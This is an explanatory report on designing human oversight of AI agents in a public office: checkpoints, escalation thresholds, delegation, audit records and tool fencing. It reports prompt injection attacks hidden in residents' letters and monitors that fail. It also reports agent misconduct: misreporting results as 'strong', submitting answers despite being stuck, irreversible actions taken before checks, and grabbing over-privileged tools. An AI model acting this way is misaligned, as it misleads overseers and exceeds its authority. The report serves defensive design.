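Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. As a result, Green argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposed making the agency responsible rather than the individual reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

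Others accept much of the evidence but draw a narrower conclusion. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points to cases where oversight worked, such as British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from self-driving cars. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. It argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. Walter (2023) likewise recommends human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

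The catch rates above support this narrower view. They range from 13.6% to 75.8%, which is too wide a range to support a general claim that people can't oversee software, or to let an office assume that its own staff can. Green and these critics largely agree on the practical point that someone should have to show that reviewers catch errors before anyone relies on those reviewers.

*Better together* defends human oversight on different grounds, connecting it with accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. On this view, a person who can listen to the resident and answer for the refusal is valuable even if they catch few errors. This is a reasonable defence of having an official decide the parking objection, but it gives little support to a checkpoint where a clerk approves hundreds of emails and never speaks to anyone affected.

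### What may make review work

The most popular proposal is to ask people less often, about larger pieces of work. The difference between plans and single commands in Anthropic's data gives this some support, as does *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions eventually makes the system less safe, because each extra request leaves less attention for a riskier one later. The paper shows what would follow from fatigue but does not test the model on people.

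Yan's experiment suggests that showing reviewers fewer prompts isn't enough to make them check each one more closely. In one condition, 35 participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who were asked to approve every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this condition, which weakens the comparison.

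Where checkpoints are placed may matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed in *When Should Users Check?* that people who find an error diagnose it, correct it and then have to redo everything that followed. A single check at the end can therefore waste a whole run, while checking every step is tedious. Their model places checks to minimise expected total time. In a test with 48 people, this schedule took 13.54% less time than one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This is good evidence that the schedule saves time, but it doesn't establish that people missed fewer errors. For the mail sorter, a sensible compromise would be one checkpoint after it chooses the unit and writes the summary, but before it sends anything.

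Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* because people who see a recommendation first tend to anchor on it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike such systems. Recording a judgement first also removes much of the time saving, since the clerk still has to do the task. Naming the responsible unit takes a few seconds after reading the letter, so an office could ask for it in every case or in a random sample. Asking an official to decide a whole benefits claim twice would take much longer.

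Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the agent's outputs and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure the share of errors reviewers catch. It is less clear whether they also raise that share, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test their recommendation. Planted errors may help because, if reviewers become careless when errors are rare, seeing them more often could keep reviewers attentive. The office would have to make sure that a planted error never reaches a real resident if a reviewer approves it, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen. Staff might also learn to recognise planted errors, or reasonably object if managers used the scores to rate their performance.

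Only indirect evidence supports limiting how long someone reviews. The decline from 17% to 5% suggests that a tired reviewer is nearly useless, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation and shifts. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's observation that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules. A cap on approvals per session would address both problems if the office also hired enough reviewers. But even a rested reviewer catches only 17% of errors, so breaks can only supplement better evidence on the screen.

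### Can software do the reviewing?

An automated reviewer, often a second AI model, doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment its catch rate stayed flat regardless of session length. But it can enforce only the limits it has been given.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three coding products, including Claude Code. The checks approved 54% to 93% of actions that the user was not entitled to authorise under the benchmark's rules. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the check approved this.

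These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's 89%, because the tasks were different. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting old files is normal work unless the files belong to someone else. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results contained the rule that the action broke. A human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

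When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files and which parts of the system the agent could change, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked far fewer permitted ones. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. In 384 complete reruns with the rules in place, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers derived the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so an office that writes its own rules will probably leave gaps. Even so, a written rule that the mail sorter may forward letters only to units in its own department, and may never include health data, seems like an easy improvement for both software and clerks.

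Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that reviews actions without relying on a model's judgement. It tracks which data went into each file and compares the pending action with the user's instruction. When the monitor was used to block actions, two small agents carried out 6 and 7 harmful actions in 120 attacks, down from 52 and 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor relies on complete records of what the agent did, which an office with several old systems may not have. When some records were missing, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%, because the monitor also blocked actions it couldn't assess.

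An automated reviewer can't satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight by itself. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, so a second program can help them but can't replace them. Similarly, under the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, a benefit refusal is still solely automated if one model makes it and another approves it. An office could therefore break the law by replacing its human reviewers with an automated check, even one that catches six times as many errors.

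If no such duty applies, as is probably true of forwarding the parking letter, the office can use whichever method catches more errors. If one does, the office can run the automated check first and leave the decision to an official. This protects people only if the official takes the warning seriously. In another of Yan's conditions, a model reviewed the agent's actions and referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants. The prompts described each action neutrally, without a recommendation, and participants approved 46.1% of them. An official who receives a flagged case should at least see which rule the action may break and what evidence is missing.

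## Escalation to people and delegation to other agents

A clerk who checks every email from the mail sorter finds that most are sorted correctly, which is probably one reason reviewers miss so many errors. With escalation, the clerk sees only the cases that meet a trigger, such as low confidence. Safin and Balta recommend escalation where an agent's reliability varies between inputs and designers can't predict which cases will need a person. The main risk is that a wrong answer won't meet the trigger, so nobody will check it.

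### Four kinds of trigger

Safin and Balta define escalation as a pause that the agent itself initiates, but other parts of the system can start one too.

| Trigger | Example in the mail office | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own doubt | The model reports that two units seem equally responsible | Wrong answers that the model rates as certain |
| A separate classifier's score | A program trained on past mail gives the proposed unit a probability of 0.81 | Unusual letters that still get a high score |
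| A rule about the case type | Every letter that mentions a court goes to a clerk | Risks for which nobody wrote a rule |
| A spent budget | Three lookups in a row have failed | Wrong answers reached at the first attempt |

Rules are the easiest trigger to audit, because anyone can read the rule and check whether the software applied it. The free-text field in German tax returns is one such trigger. Models also seem good at following written rules. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on cases where a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Every error was an unnecessary question. But the policies were short and clear, and an office's real rules may conflict or leave gaps.

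A failure budget, which makes an agent ask for help after a set number of failures, doesn't require an estimate of confidence. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) built an agent for the computer game Minecraft that consults a human expert after repeated failures, where a failure means running out of steps on a sub-task. On hard tasks, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, the success rate rose from 10% without help to 82% with it. Allowing more failures before each request saved the expert's time, but success on the pickaxe task fell sharply once the limit exceeded three. Budgets work well when failure is obvious, but a mail sorter that sends the parking letter to the wrong unit doesn't register a failure and so doesn't ask for help.

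### Why a confidently wrong agent never escalates

The other two triggers depend on a probability that the answer is right. That probability is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 90 of every 100 answers rated at 90% are correct. If an office escalates everything below 95%, a wrong answer that the agent rates at 99% is not escalated. An agent that rates all its answers this highly will never escalate, however many are wrong.

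*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the probability that it worked. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the success rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Sorting mail is much easier than these tasks, so the gap in an office would probably be smaller, but the office still has to measure it on its own cases.

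The score must be calibrated, but it must also separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the mail sorter is right 97% of the time and gives every letter a score of 97%. It is perfectly calibrated, but the score can't help anyone choose which letters to check. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a successful solution received a higher estimate than a failed one. When the second agent inspected finished work, this happened between 51% and 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. Statistical rescaling made the GPT agent's estimates almost perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't improve the separation because it leaves the cases in the same order.

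Watching for falling confidence during a run didn't help much either. Confidence estimates fell as work progressed in 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs, by about the same amount whether the solution later succeeded or failed. An escalation rule based on this drop would mostly have interrupted runs at random.

### Setting the threshold

With a usable probability, an office can calculate when a review is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the agent is right. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of an error is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If a person who is always right takes over, the cost is that of the review. The office should therefore escalate when:

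(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a misdirected letter costs 60 euros and a review costs 3 euros, half for three minutes of a clerk's time and half for the interruption and delay. The office should escalate when the chance of error, 1 − p, is more than 3/60, or p is below 0.95. At p = 0.90, the expected cost of an error is 6 euros, so a review is worthwhile. At p = 0.98, it is 1.20 euros, which is less than the cost of a review.

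DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated, and that any systematic bias raises the cost. If the agent overstates every probability by four percentage points, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.91. A letter with a true probability of 0.92 then skips review, even though its expected error cost is 4.80 euros.

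Their formula assumes that the human is always right. To correct for reviewers who also make mistakes, let c be their catch rate and f the share of correct answers they wrongly change. The office should then escalate when:

[(1 − p) × c − p × f] × cost of an error > cost of a review

If reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly change 0.2% of correct answers, the threshold falls slightly, from 0.95 to about 0.935. If they catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, it falls to about 0.62, so they are worth consulting only when the agent has more than about a 38% chance of being wrong. The lower threshold saves review time but lets many more errors through. Reviewers may catch a larger share of errors in escalated cases than at a checkpoint, because errors are more common in those cases and the clerk knows that something triggered the pause. An office should therefore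 measure the catch rate for escalated cases separately from the rate at checkpoints.

The choice of threshold also determines how much work reaches people. In this hypothetical example, an office handles 10,000 letters and compares two thresholds, assuming that clerks correct every error in the letters they receive:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent to people | 1,500 | 3,000 |
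| Review time | 75 hours | 150 hours |
| Errors among the other letters | 85 (1% of 8,500) | 28 (0.4% of 7,000) |
| Cost of reviews | €4,500 | €9,000 |
| Cost of remaining errors | €5,100 | €1,680 |
| Total cost | €9,600 | €10,680 |

The higher threshold leaves a third as many errors but costs more overall. Only 57 of the additional 1,500 letters, or 3.8%, would have gone wrong, so each extra review saves an average of 2.28 euros and costs 3. The higher threshold becomes worthwhile once an error costs more than about 79 euros, or about 99 euros if clerks catch only 80% of errors. If the score were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising the threshold would add reviews without lowering the error rate in the remaining letters.

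A single threshold won't suit all mail. Misdirecting a letter that contains an objection about to miss its deadline might cost 600 euros, so the threshold for such letters should be 0.995. A rule based on case type can apply this stricter threshold to them.

Leaving a model to work out when to escalate is risky. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with the likely accuracy of a prediction. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from just over 50% to above 90%, and neither size nor model family explained the difference. Telling one small model that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of correct escalation decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised that share to 78.8%.

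After training on worked examples of the calculation, the same model made almost no mistakes. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. An office can avoid this by having ordinary software compare a tested score with the threshold.

### Do agents stop at the right moments?

Agents sometimes stop without a person interrupting them. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A Claude model also classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Claude Code also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

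It is a good sign that the agent asks more questions on harder tasks, but this doesn't show that it asks about the right things. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. The study also couldn't count how often the agent failed to ask when it should have.

Tests with known gaps in the instructions can count how many of the gaps an agent asks about. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them vague. The agents could ask a simulated human, which revealed a fact only if the question was about it. Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to work out what to ask. The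 best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, asked questions covering 61% of the gaps in these tasks, and just over half of its questions were relevant.

The test is severe, because an agent had to find every gap to pass. The GPT models rarely asked questions and instead went ahead on wrong assumptions. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. An office might therefore benefit somewhat from software that looks for such statements and pauses the run.

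Trinh and colleagues also found that agents discover many of the gaps only during the work. Claude found 61% of the gaps with access to the database but only 11% without it. Asking once at the start of a case whether anything is unclear would miss most of them, so the agent has to be able to escalate partway through.

An agent may do something irreversible before it reports a problem to a person. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline or query. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in less than half. Some agents cancelled a flight, found that no suitable replacement existed and only then reported the problem. Similarly, an agent in a public office could close a case before checking whether the resident had sent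 another letter. Designers can prevent this by requiring the check before the agent can close the case.

An agent may also ask the user less often in practice than a written test suggests. Pochampally showed ten models proposed actions and asked whether to go ahead, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked the user less often when they had to act. One model asked in 47.5% of the written judgements but 4.2% of the tasks. The two formats differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but an office should test escalation by having the agent carry out tasks.

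Anthropic says it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Training seems to help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, both its questions and its success rate improved, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on. These tests mostly used models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

A separate model can also make the decision. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small model to review each action an agent proposes and choose whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse it. Reasons to ask include a missing payment amount, unclear authority, two files with the same name and an unchecked assumption. The model interrupted 5.1% of actions that should have gone ahead and let through 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The corresponding rates were 13.5% and 14.8%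 for Claude Opus 4.7, and 8.3% and 27.5% for GPT-5.5.

Safety Sentry had an advantage in this comparison because its training examples came from the same labelling process as the test, while the other models got only instructions. Two language models produced the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. On an email service not in its training data, Safety Sentry let through 7.7% of the actions it should have asked about, but its unnecessary interruptions rose to 16.5%. These figures are probably a better guide to what an office would see at first.

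An office can also adjust Safety Sentry's threshold without retraining it. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password service and 0.38 for a ticketing system, which fits the idea that more serious mistakes need a stricter threshold. Refusals don't depend on this setting, so an office can reduce interruptions without having to allow more dangerous actions.

### What a good handover contains

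How well escalation works also depends on what the person receives. In one version of Wang and colleagues' experiment, the expert got the agent's raw activity log, and in another, a trained model asked the expert specific questions and turned the answers into a plan. On hard tasks, the success rate was 68% with the log and 82% with the questions, and the expert spent 310 seconds with the log and 79 seconds with the questions. Only ten people took part, all with experience of the game, and the model's help with the plan may account for some of the improvement. Still, an expert who gets a log has to work out what went wrong before they can help.

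An agent's questions to people need careful design. In Pochampally's tests, the researcher answered every question from an agent with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then acted after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 65% of questions that offered an alternative and 33% of questions about timing. A bare "yes" doesn't answer a question like "Should I send this now or wait for the missing form?", so the software should offer a button for each choice.

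For the parking letter, a useful handover would show the original letter and the exact pending action, as a checkpoint should, and add:

- the reason for the pause, such as "two units may be responsible";
- what the agent has already done, especially anything it has sent or changed;
- one question that the clerk can answer, with the possible answers;
- the deadline, and what happens if nobody replies.

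If nobody replies, the agent should normally keep waiting and the software should alert another clerk. If the agent instead sent the letter to the most likely unit after an hour, it would gain autonomy whenever the office was short of staff. The person who receives the case also needs the authority to settle it, or the case will be delayed again.

### Delegation and how errors pass between agents

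Delegation sends a step to another agent instead of a person. For example, the mail sorter might pass a long letter to an agent that specialises in summaries, then use the summary to choose a unit. This raises autonomy if a clerk used to write the summary, because one fewer person sees the letter, but human involvement stays the same if the sorter used to write it. Safin and Balta consider delegation suitable for well-defined sub-tasks that an agent can handle reliably and that the law doesn't reserve for a person.

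Sending a doubtful case to a stronger model is also delegation, even when the system's designers call it escalation. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a junior model that estimates its chance of success as it works and defers to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. How well this works again depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, and the main evidence comes from simulations. Where no rule requires a human decision, the method might send fewer cases to a clerk.

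An agent can work correctly on the input it receives and still produce a wrong result. Suppose the summariser leaves out the deciding fact in 2% of letters. The sorter chooses the right unit for 99% of complete summaries and gives every choice a score of 99%. If every incomplete summary leads to a wrong choice, about 300 of 10,000 letters go to the wrong unit, instead of the 100 expected from the score. The 200 letters with incomplete summaries have the same high score as the rest, so none of them triggers an escalation.

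One remedy is to pass on the original letter with the summary, though the sorter then has more to read and the office saves less. The summariser should also be able to return "unclear" or a low score, and the software should pass that warning to the next agent. Otherwise, the next agent receives a doubtful reading of a smudged date with no sign that it is doubtful.

Adding an agent to check the work may help less than it seems. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main difficulty. An agent that saw the finished code gave it an 82% chance because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. Agreement between agents is also weak evidence that they are correct. Across all the tasks, three models from different companies agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, and only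 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Telling the checking agent to look for faults worked better, reducing the share of failed solutions that it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. But the instruction lowered the GPT agent's estimates for good and bad work alike, so that agent was no better at finding the failures. An office could ask its checking agent to name a fact in the letter that contradicts the chosen unit, then test on known cases whether the answers help.

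Delegation can also increase an agent's agency. If the sorter can't open health files, it may still get their contents by asking an agent with access to summarize them. The sorter's access limits must therefore also apply to what other agents return to it.

### What an audit record must hold

Safin and Balta warn that errors from a sub-agent are harder to attribute than errors in a direct human decision. An audit record has to let an outsider reconstruct what happened, on what basis and by whom. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but leaves most of their contents open. For a chain of agents, the record needs at least the following for every step:

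- the case, the time and the earlier step that requested this one;
- the agent, its model version, its instructions and its available tools;
- the exact input, including anything another agent supplied;
- each tool call and result, and the output that went to the next step;
- any confidence score, with the threshold and rules in force at the time;
- any human reviewer, what the screen showed and what the reviewer decided;
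- the final action, and whether it changed an official record.

With this information, an investigator can work backwards from a misdirected letter to the first step that received adequate input and produced a bad output. If the summary mentioned the objection and the sorter still chose the wrong unit, the sorter made the error. If the summary left out the objection, the investigator looks at the summariser, or at the scanner if the scanned text was already garbled. The fault may also lie with a person. A letter with a score of 0.93 might have gone out unchecked because a manager had lowered the threshold to 0.90 the week before. Without a history of the settings, the investigator would blame only the sorter.

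Once the office finds the faulty step, it knows what to repair and which other cases to reopen, though this doesn't settle who is legally responsible. If a new version of the summariser caused the error, staff can search for every letter that version handled.

Software outside the agents should write the record, and no agent should be able to edit it. Chen and colleagues include tampering with audit evidence among the actions their model should refuse, but an agent without write access to the record can't tamper with it. The record will contain sensitive material, such as the medical details of the resident's parent. An office can limit the exposure by storing a reference to the letter in the case file instead of another full copy, along with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to the letter.

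### Can a second agent explain the decision?

Some systems, such as Safin and Balta's document sorter, use a second agent to write a justification for each decision. Safin and Balta argue that this preserves the audit trail because every item gets an explanation, whether or not a person reviews it. That consistency is useful, but the explanation may not give the real reason for the decision. The second agent receives a summary and the proposed unit, and writes reasons why that unit could be right, without access to the process that chose it. For example, the sorting program might have picked the permit unit because of a letterhead, while the justification cites the resident's objection.

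An agent's statements about its own work can be unreliable. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, describes an agent that called the state of its system "strong" when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. A second agent that relied on such a statement would repeat the error in its own explanation.

An office can test the second agent's justifications by giving it some letters deliberately assigned to the wrong unit. If the agent justifies these assignments just as convincingly, its reasons don't show whether a decision is correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' findings suggest that the reasons may even lower the share of errors caught.

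The office can test what a decision depended on by changing one detail and running the sorter again. If the parking letter still goes to permit objections after someone removes the objection, the objection probably wasn't the reason. Pochampally's benchmark uses pairs of this kind. A simple keyword rule agreed with human judgements more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs in which an important detail had changed. The office should run each version several times because a model's answer may vary between runs.

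A generated justification can still help a clerk who has the letter open, because the clerk can check a claim such as "The second paragraph objects to the refusal" in seconds. The audit record should label the justification as text that another agent wrote after the decision, and store it separately from the inputs, scores and tool calls. If an official later refuses the permit, the refusal should give only reasons that the official has checked against the file and is prepared to defend.

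## Choosing the agent's tools and fencing them in

Checkpoints and escalation stop an error only if a person or a trigger catches it. An office can also make some errors impossible by choosing which tools the agent gets (tool provisioning) or limiting what those tools accept (tool fencing). For example, the mail sorter can't email anyone if it has no email tool, and it can email only colleagues if its tool accepts only internal addresses. A prompt instruction such as "write only to internal units" doesn't make the error impossible, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

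### Why a prompt instruction is not a fence

Safin and Balta observe that organisations often choose tools for each deployment, so the same model may have read-only access to a database in one service and write access in another. When an office removes a tool, calls to it have to fail. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that hiding a tool from the agent isn't enough if the software would still run a call that names it.

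Fencing works at two levels. A resource-level fence restricts which targets a tool can reach. For example, the sorter's lookup tool might search only the parking register, or a retrieval tool only one collection of documents. A parameter-level fence restricts the values in a call, usually with a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values. A tool that prepares case records could accept a date, a reference number and a subject but have no field for the decision, because only an official may enter it. Safin and Balta recommend a fence when the agent needs a tool that reaches further than the task requires.

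Millstone and colleagues tested how much software enforcement adds to rules in the prompt. They gave four models 71 tasks in imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests, and ran each task three times. The agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt. In one condition, software outside the model also checked every call and filtered every response. A run failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% with the prompt rules alone and 0.2% when the software was added.

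The prompt rules mainly changed the agents' final answers. They cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5%, for agents with no rules, to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, down from 55.1%, and forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. An agent may therefore have read protected data or acted on it even if its answer doesn't reveal any.

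The researchers work at Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of this software, and they chose tasks in which the software would usually have to intervene. The 57.6% is therefore not an estimate for everyday mail. When they weighted each group of similar tasks equally, the reduction was still large, at 41.2 percentage points.

### Least privilege

Choosing an agent's tools and fencing them in both apply the security principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access it needs for its task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have access to all their tools whether or not the current task needs them. Developers can work out what access a conventional program needs because its job is fixed, but a language model's needs vary with the request. An office that uses an agent only to sort mail avoids much of this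 difficulty, because the job takes the same few tools every day.

Designers can't rely on the agent to choose the least powerful tool. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, across 544 scenarios. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) explores two remedies: a prompt that tells agents to prefer less powerful tools, and training that teaches them to use greater privileges only as a last resort. If the task never needs the powerful tool, removing that tool is simpler.

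The right permissions also depend on how the agent does the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that can process records for a report either locally or through an outside service. Both methods produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another organisation. An agent allowed to read a letter therefore shouldn't automatically be allowed to send it to an online summariser.

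Someone still has to write the rules, and a model may do this badly. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making the models more cautious would not fix both problems. The office could instead ask a clerk to review a sample of old letters and note which records and units each one needed.

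### From an email tool to a dispatch tool

Suppose the mail sorter has a free-form email tool that accepts any recipient, subject, message and attachment. The office replaces it with a dispatch tool that accepts only an item number and a code for one of 40 internal units. When the model calls the new tool, ordinary software does the rest:

1. It checks that the code is on the list of 40 units.
2. It checks that the item number matches the letter in the current run, and that the letter has not already gone out.
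3. It looks up the unit's address in the office directory.
4. It attaches the original letter and adds a standard subject line.
5. It sends the email and logs the call.

If either check fails, the letter is not sent and the model receives an error message. After a second failure, the software could pass the letter to a clerk.

| Errors the dispatch tool rules out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|
| Sending the letter to an address outside the office | Choosing the wrong one of the 40 units |
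| Inventing or mistyping an address | Using an address that is out of date in the directory |
| Attaching another resident's letter | Sending health details to a unit that shouldn't see them |
| Adding false statements to the message | Sending a letter about two matters to only one unit |
| Sending the same letter twice | Overlooking an urgent deadline |

The dispatch tool may barely change the number of errors but greatly reduce their cost. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails go wrong. Ninety reach the wrong unit, at 60 euros each, and 10 reach an outsider, at 2,000 euros each, for a total of 25,400 euros. With the tool, even if all 10 outside emails went to a wrong unit instead, the total would be 6,000 euros. The office would cut its loss by more than three-quarters with no improvement in the model's accuracy.

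The new tool also has no field for the summary the sorter used to send. The office could add one, but then the model could again put the parent's medical details or an invented fact into the email. A 300-character limit would reduce the amount that could leak but wouldn't prevent leaks. If the receiving units can manage with the original letter, the tool is safer without the field.

### Letters that contain instructions

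Anyone can write to a public office, so any letter the agent reads could contain a prompt injection, which is text with hidden instructions for the agent. The model receives both the office's instructions and the letter as text, and may not reliably tell them apart. Telling it to ignore every request in a letter would not work, because residents write to request things.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation. They compare it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who isn't entitled to it. Someone who writes a letter to the office can't open other residents' files or send email from the office's account, but the agent reading it might be able to do both.

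A fence outside the model still holds when the model is misled, because the model can only output a request. The dispatch tool checks that request against its list without interpreting the letter. Whatever a letter contains, the worst this tool can do is send it to the wrong internal unit. The office can work this out in advance without predicting how the model will behave.

This argument holds only if every route to the action passes through the check, the check is correct, and the agent cannot change it. The dispatch tool would protect little if the agent also had a web browser with an open email account.

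*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested a system of this kind, assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. When the software approves an action, it takes a digital fingerprint of the exact request, and a separate program checks that fingerprint before carrying the action out. If the recipient has changed in between, the request fails. The system blocked all 25 hostile requests and accepted all 4 legitimate ones. The researchers wrote these tests themselves, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed.

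SecureClaw also limits what the model can read, since a check on outgoing actions can't undo a disclosure that has already happened inside the system. It stores sensitive documents separately and gives the model a reference number and a short summary, much as the dispatch tool uses an item number. In a small test, removing the reference numbers led to leaks between agents in 5 of 24 attacked runs, compared with none with them in place.

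For high-risk systems, Nannini and colleagues expect the AI Act's cybersecurity standard to cover how an agent's architecture manages its access rights.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the letter

Restricting a single tool doesn't stop a letter from influencing which tools the agent calls. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

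The first model is given the user's request but not the untrusted material. It writes a plan as a short computer program. For the mail sorter, the plan might be to read the letter, get a unit code from the second model and call the dispatch tool. The second model reads the letter but has no tools, so it can only return a value such as "unit 17". Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against written rules. A rule could block text from a health file if the receiving unit has no right to see it.

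An instruction hidden in the letter could therefore change the unit code but could not add a step to the plan. It could still affect which of the planned steps the program takes, including which of the 40 units receives the letter. CaMeL would not prevent a misleading letter from reaching the wrong unit.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. In the attacks that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to another. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. An office could apply the same principle by passing a letter's summary to the next agent as labelled data instead of pasting it into a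 prompt.

Newer models resist these attacks much better, even without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of attempts against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Fences are still useful, because Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the test used a fixed set of attacks and that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large trial. Fences also stop ordinary mistakes.

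### What the limits cost

Limits can also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 programming tasks under normal and strict conditions. The strict conditions allowed access to only 205 internet domains, made most system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports the drawbacks of a system that Zhou and Zhang describe as tracking an agent's earlier actions and rejecting prohibited combinations.

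| Limits | Successful attacks or violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone and colleagues: outside checks added to prompt rules | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |
| Ma and Schmid: SecureClaw | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues: CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer, on a separate set of tasks |
| *Bounded Agents*: checks on combined actions | Not compared here | 8.6 points fewer |
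| Davidovich and colleagues: strict computer settings | Not measured | 7.1 to 18.3 points fewer |

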